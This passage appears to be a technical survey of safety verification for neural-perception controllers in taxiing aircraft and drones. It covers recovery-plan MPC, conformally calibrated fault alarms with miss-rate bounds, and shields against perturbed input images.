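Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, address this by building a separate model for each condition. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. For a stretch of bright or dark taxiing, their program computes a vector b₁, which gives the probability of failure from each starting state, and a matrix A₁, which gives the probabilities of ending in each safe state. If a second stretch has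 failure probabilities b₂, the probability of failure over both is

b₁ + A₁b₂.

Further rules bound the risk when the number and order of bright and dark stretches aren't known in advance. But an expert still has to list the conditions and supply images for each, so a condition missing from the list isn't covered. Peper and colleagues treat this as a separate problem. They first verify a model built from recorded runs, then check whether its guarantee is valid for the environment where the system will operate.

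### Keeping a recovery plan at every step

The taxiing studies assume that an abort is safe. Sinha and colleagues instead require the controller to always have a safe fallback. They use model predictive control (MPC), in which a program plans several steps ahead, carries out the first command and then plans again. At every step, their version computes both an ordinary plan, which performs the task using the network's estimates, and a recovery plan, which uses only sensors that still work if the network fails.

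The recovery plan must end in a recovery set, a group of states in which the vehicle can stay safe without the network. This could be standing still on the runway for a taxiing aircraft, or resting on the ground, but not in the middle of a road, for a delivery drone. The plan must reach the recovery set within a fixed number of steps, even with the worst wind the designers allow for and the largest position error they consider normal.

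Both plans begin with the same command, so after carrying it out the vehicle can still follow the rest of the recovery plan. If there is no alarm, the controller looks for a new pair of plans. At least one recovery plan must exist, because the vehicle can finish the old one and then stay in the recovery set. By induction, a vehicle that starts with a recovery plan always has one. When the alarm comes, the vehicle follows the recovery plan from the previous step, which the controller computed from an estimate that was still reliable.

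The proof requires an alarm no later than the first step when the position error exceeds the normal limit. In the taxiing simulation, a step lasts one second and the aircraft travels at about 5 metres per second. If the alarm comes one step late, the latest recovery plan starts from a wrong position, and the aircraft has already moved about 5 metres under a command based on that position. A rule that waits for several bad readings before raising an alarm, like the one for the underwater vehicle following a pipeline, doesn't meet this requirement. Designers could allow for a known delay by keeping older plans usable for longer, but this would make the vehicle more cautious all the time.

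Two drone simulations show why the controller has to plan for failure in advance. In the first, the drone's vision fails while it is landing. An ordinary controller crashes it, but the new one climbs away. In the second, the drone has to cross a road on which it must never land. The new controller slows down before the road and stays able to land on the near side until it has found a plan that reaches the far side. If a controller instead waits for the failure before looking for a landing plan, the drone comes down on the road. The new controller had a perfect fault detector in both simulations, so they test only the planning.

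### Calibrating the alarm on recorded failures

A real detector produces an anomaly score, and someone has to choose how high a score triggers the alarm. Sinha and colleagues record runs in which the true position is known, find the first faulty estimate in each, and use the anomaly scores at those moments to see how high the score typically is when a fault begins. In operation, the monitor raises an alarm when enough of these recorded scores are at or below the new one.

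Suppose there are 199 recorded faults and the target miss rate δ is 5%. The monitor then raises an alarm when at least 10 of the recorded scores are lower than the new one. If the next fault comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking. The monitor misses it only if it is in the lowest 10, which has a probability of 5%. The general bound, which also covers tied scores and changes in distribution, is

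P(missed alarm, given a fault) ≤ δ + 1/(N + 1) + TV.

N is the number of recorded faults, and TV is the total variation distance between recorded and new faults. With δ = 0.05 and N = 199, the bound is 0.055 + TV. The bound applies to the whole run and doesn't grow with the number of images, because the proof needs only the first fault in a run.

The bound is useful only if the last term is small. If one in ten new faults is of a kind missing from the recordings, and the rest follow the old distribution, TV is at most 0.1 and the bound is 15.5%. For an entirely new kind of fault, TV can be 1, so the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Sinha and colleagues note that nobody can bound TV tightly without further assumptions. It is zero if the distribution of conditions stays the same and the same controller collects the data, using the true position to trigger its alarms.

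The bound also requires many recorded faults. N must be at least 20 for a limit of 5% and at least 1,000 for a limit of 0.1%, since with fewer the monitor has to raise an alarm at every step. If only one run in 1,000 contains a fault, collecting 20 would take about 20,000 runs, unless engineers seek out bad conditions. Even with enough faults, the limit is an average over all of them, so the monitor might miss every fault of a rare kind.

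But the same bound also limits the probability that a run ends in an accident, and it is pessimistic because it is calculated as if every run contained a fault. If a third of runs contain one and the miss rate is 5.5%, at most 1.8% of runs have an undetected fault.

Sinha and colleagues tested the complete system in a realistic flight simulator. The network trained on 40,000 clear-weather images, and the aircraft had to stay within 6 metres of the centre line. Position errors of up to 1.3 metres and heading errors of up to 7 degrees counted as normal. The fallback was to brake to a stop. A third of the runs included darkness, rain, snow or other disturbances. They used 100 runs for calibration and another 900 for testing.

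The miss rate stayed below the bound at every setting. False alarms were close to zero for risk limits down to 5%. With a limit of 10%, the aircraft never left the permitted area, and over 80% of the runs that the fallback stopped would otherwise have ended in failure. This result is much better than the TaxiNet guard's, although the aircraft, conditions and definitions of failure all differ.

The test runs came from the same distribution as the calibration runs, so the experiment didn't test the system on a new kind of fault. Weather can also affect the fallback. Snow on the runway may cause errors in the network's output and also lengthen the braking distance, and then the recovery plan is safe only if its model allows for poor braking. Once the aircraft has stopped, the method doesn't permit a return to normal operation.

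More recent methods restrict the controller's commands instead of waiting for an alarm. *GUARDIAN* (2026) computes a set of states an aircraft could be in if an attacker has changed its input image by a limited amount, then adjusts the command to keep the aircraft safe in all of those states. In a taxiing simulation with the same starting point, an attack made an unprotected aircraft violate its safety limits, while the protected one stayed on the runway. Each step took about 0.032 seconds.

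*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) calibrates the network's estimates with a method from the same family as Sinha and colleagues'. The taxiing model has 15 combinations of position and heading, and 15% of the images are set aside for calibration. The calibrated network can give several possible states instead of one, with a chosen probability that the true state is among them. As with the calibrated alarm, this probability is valid only while new images resemble the calibration images. *GUARDIAN* does not require this resemblance, but heavy rain can change an image far more than its limit allows.
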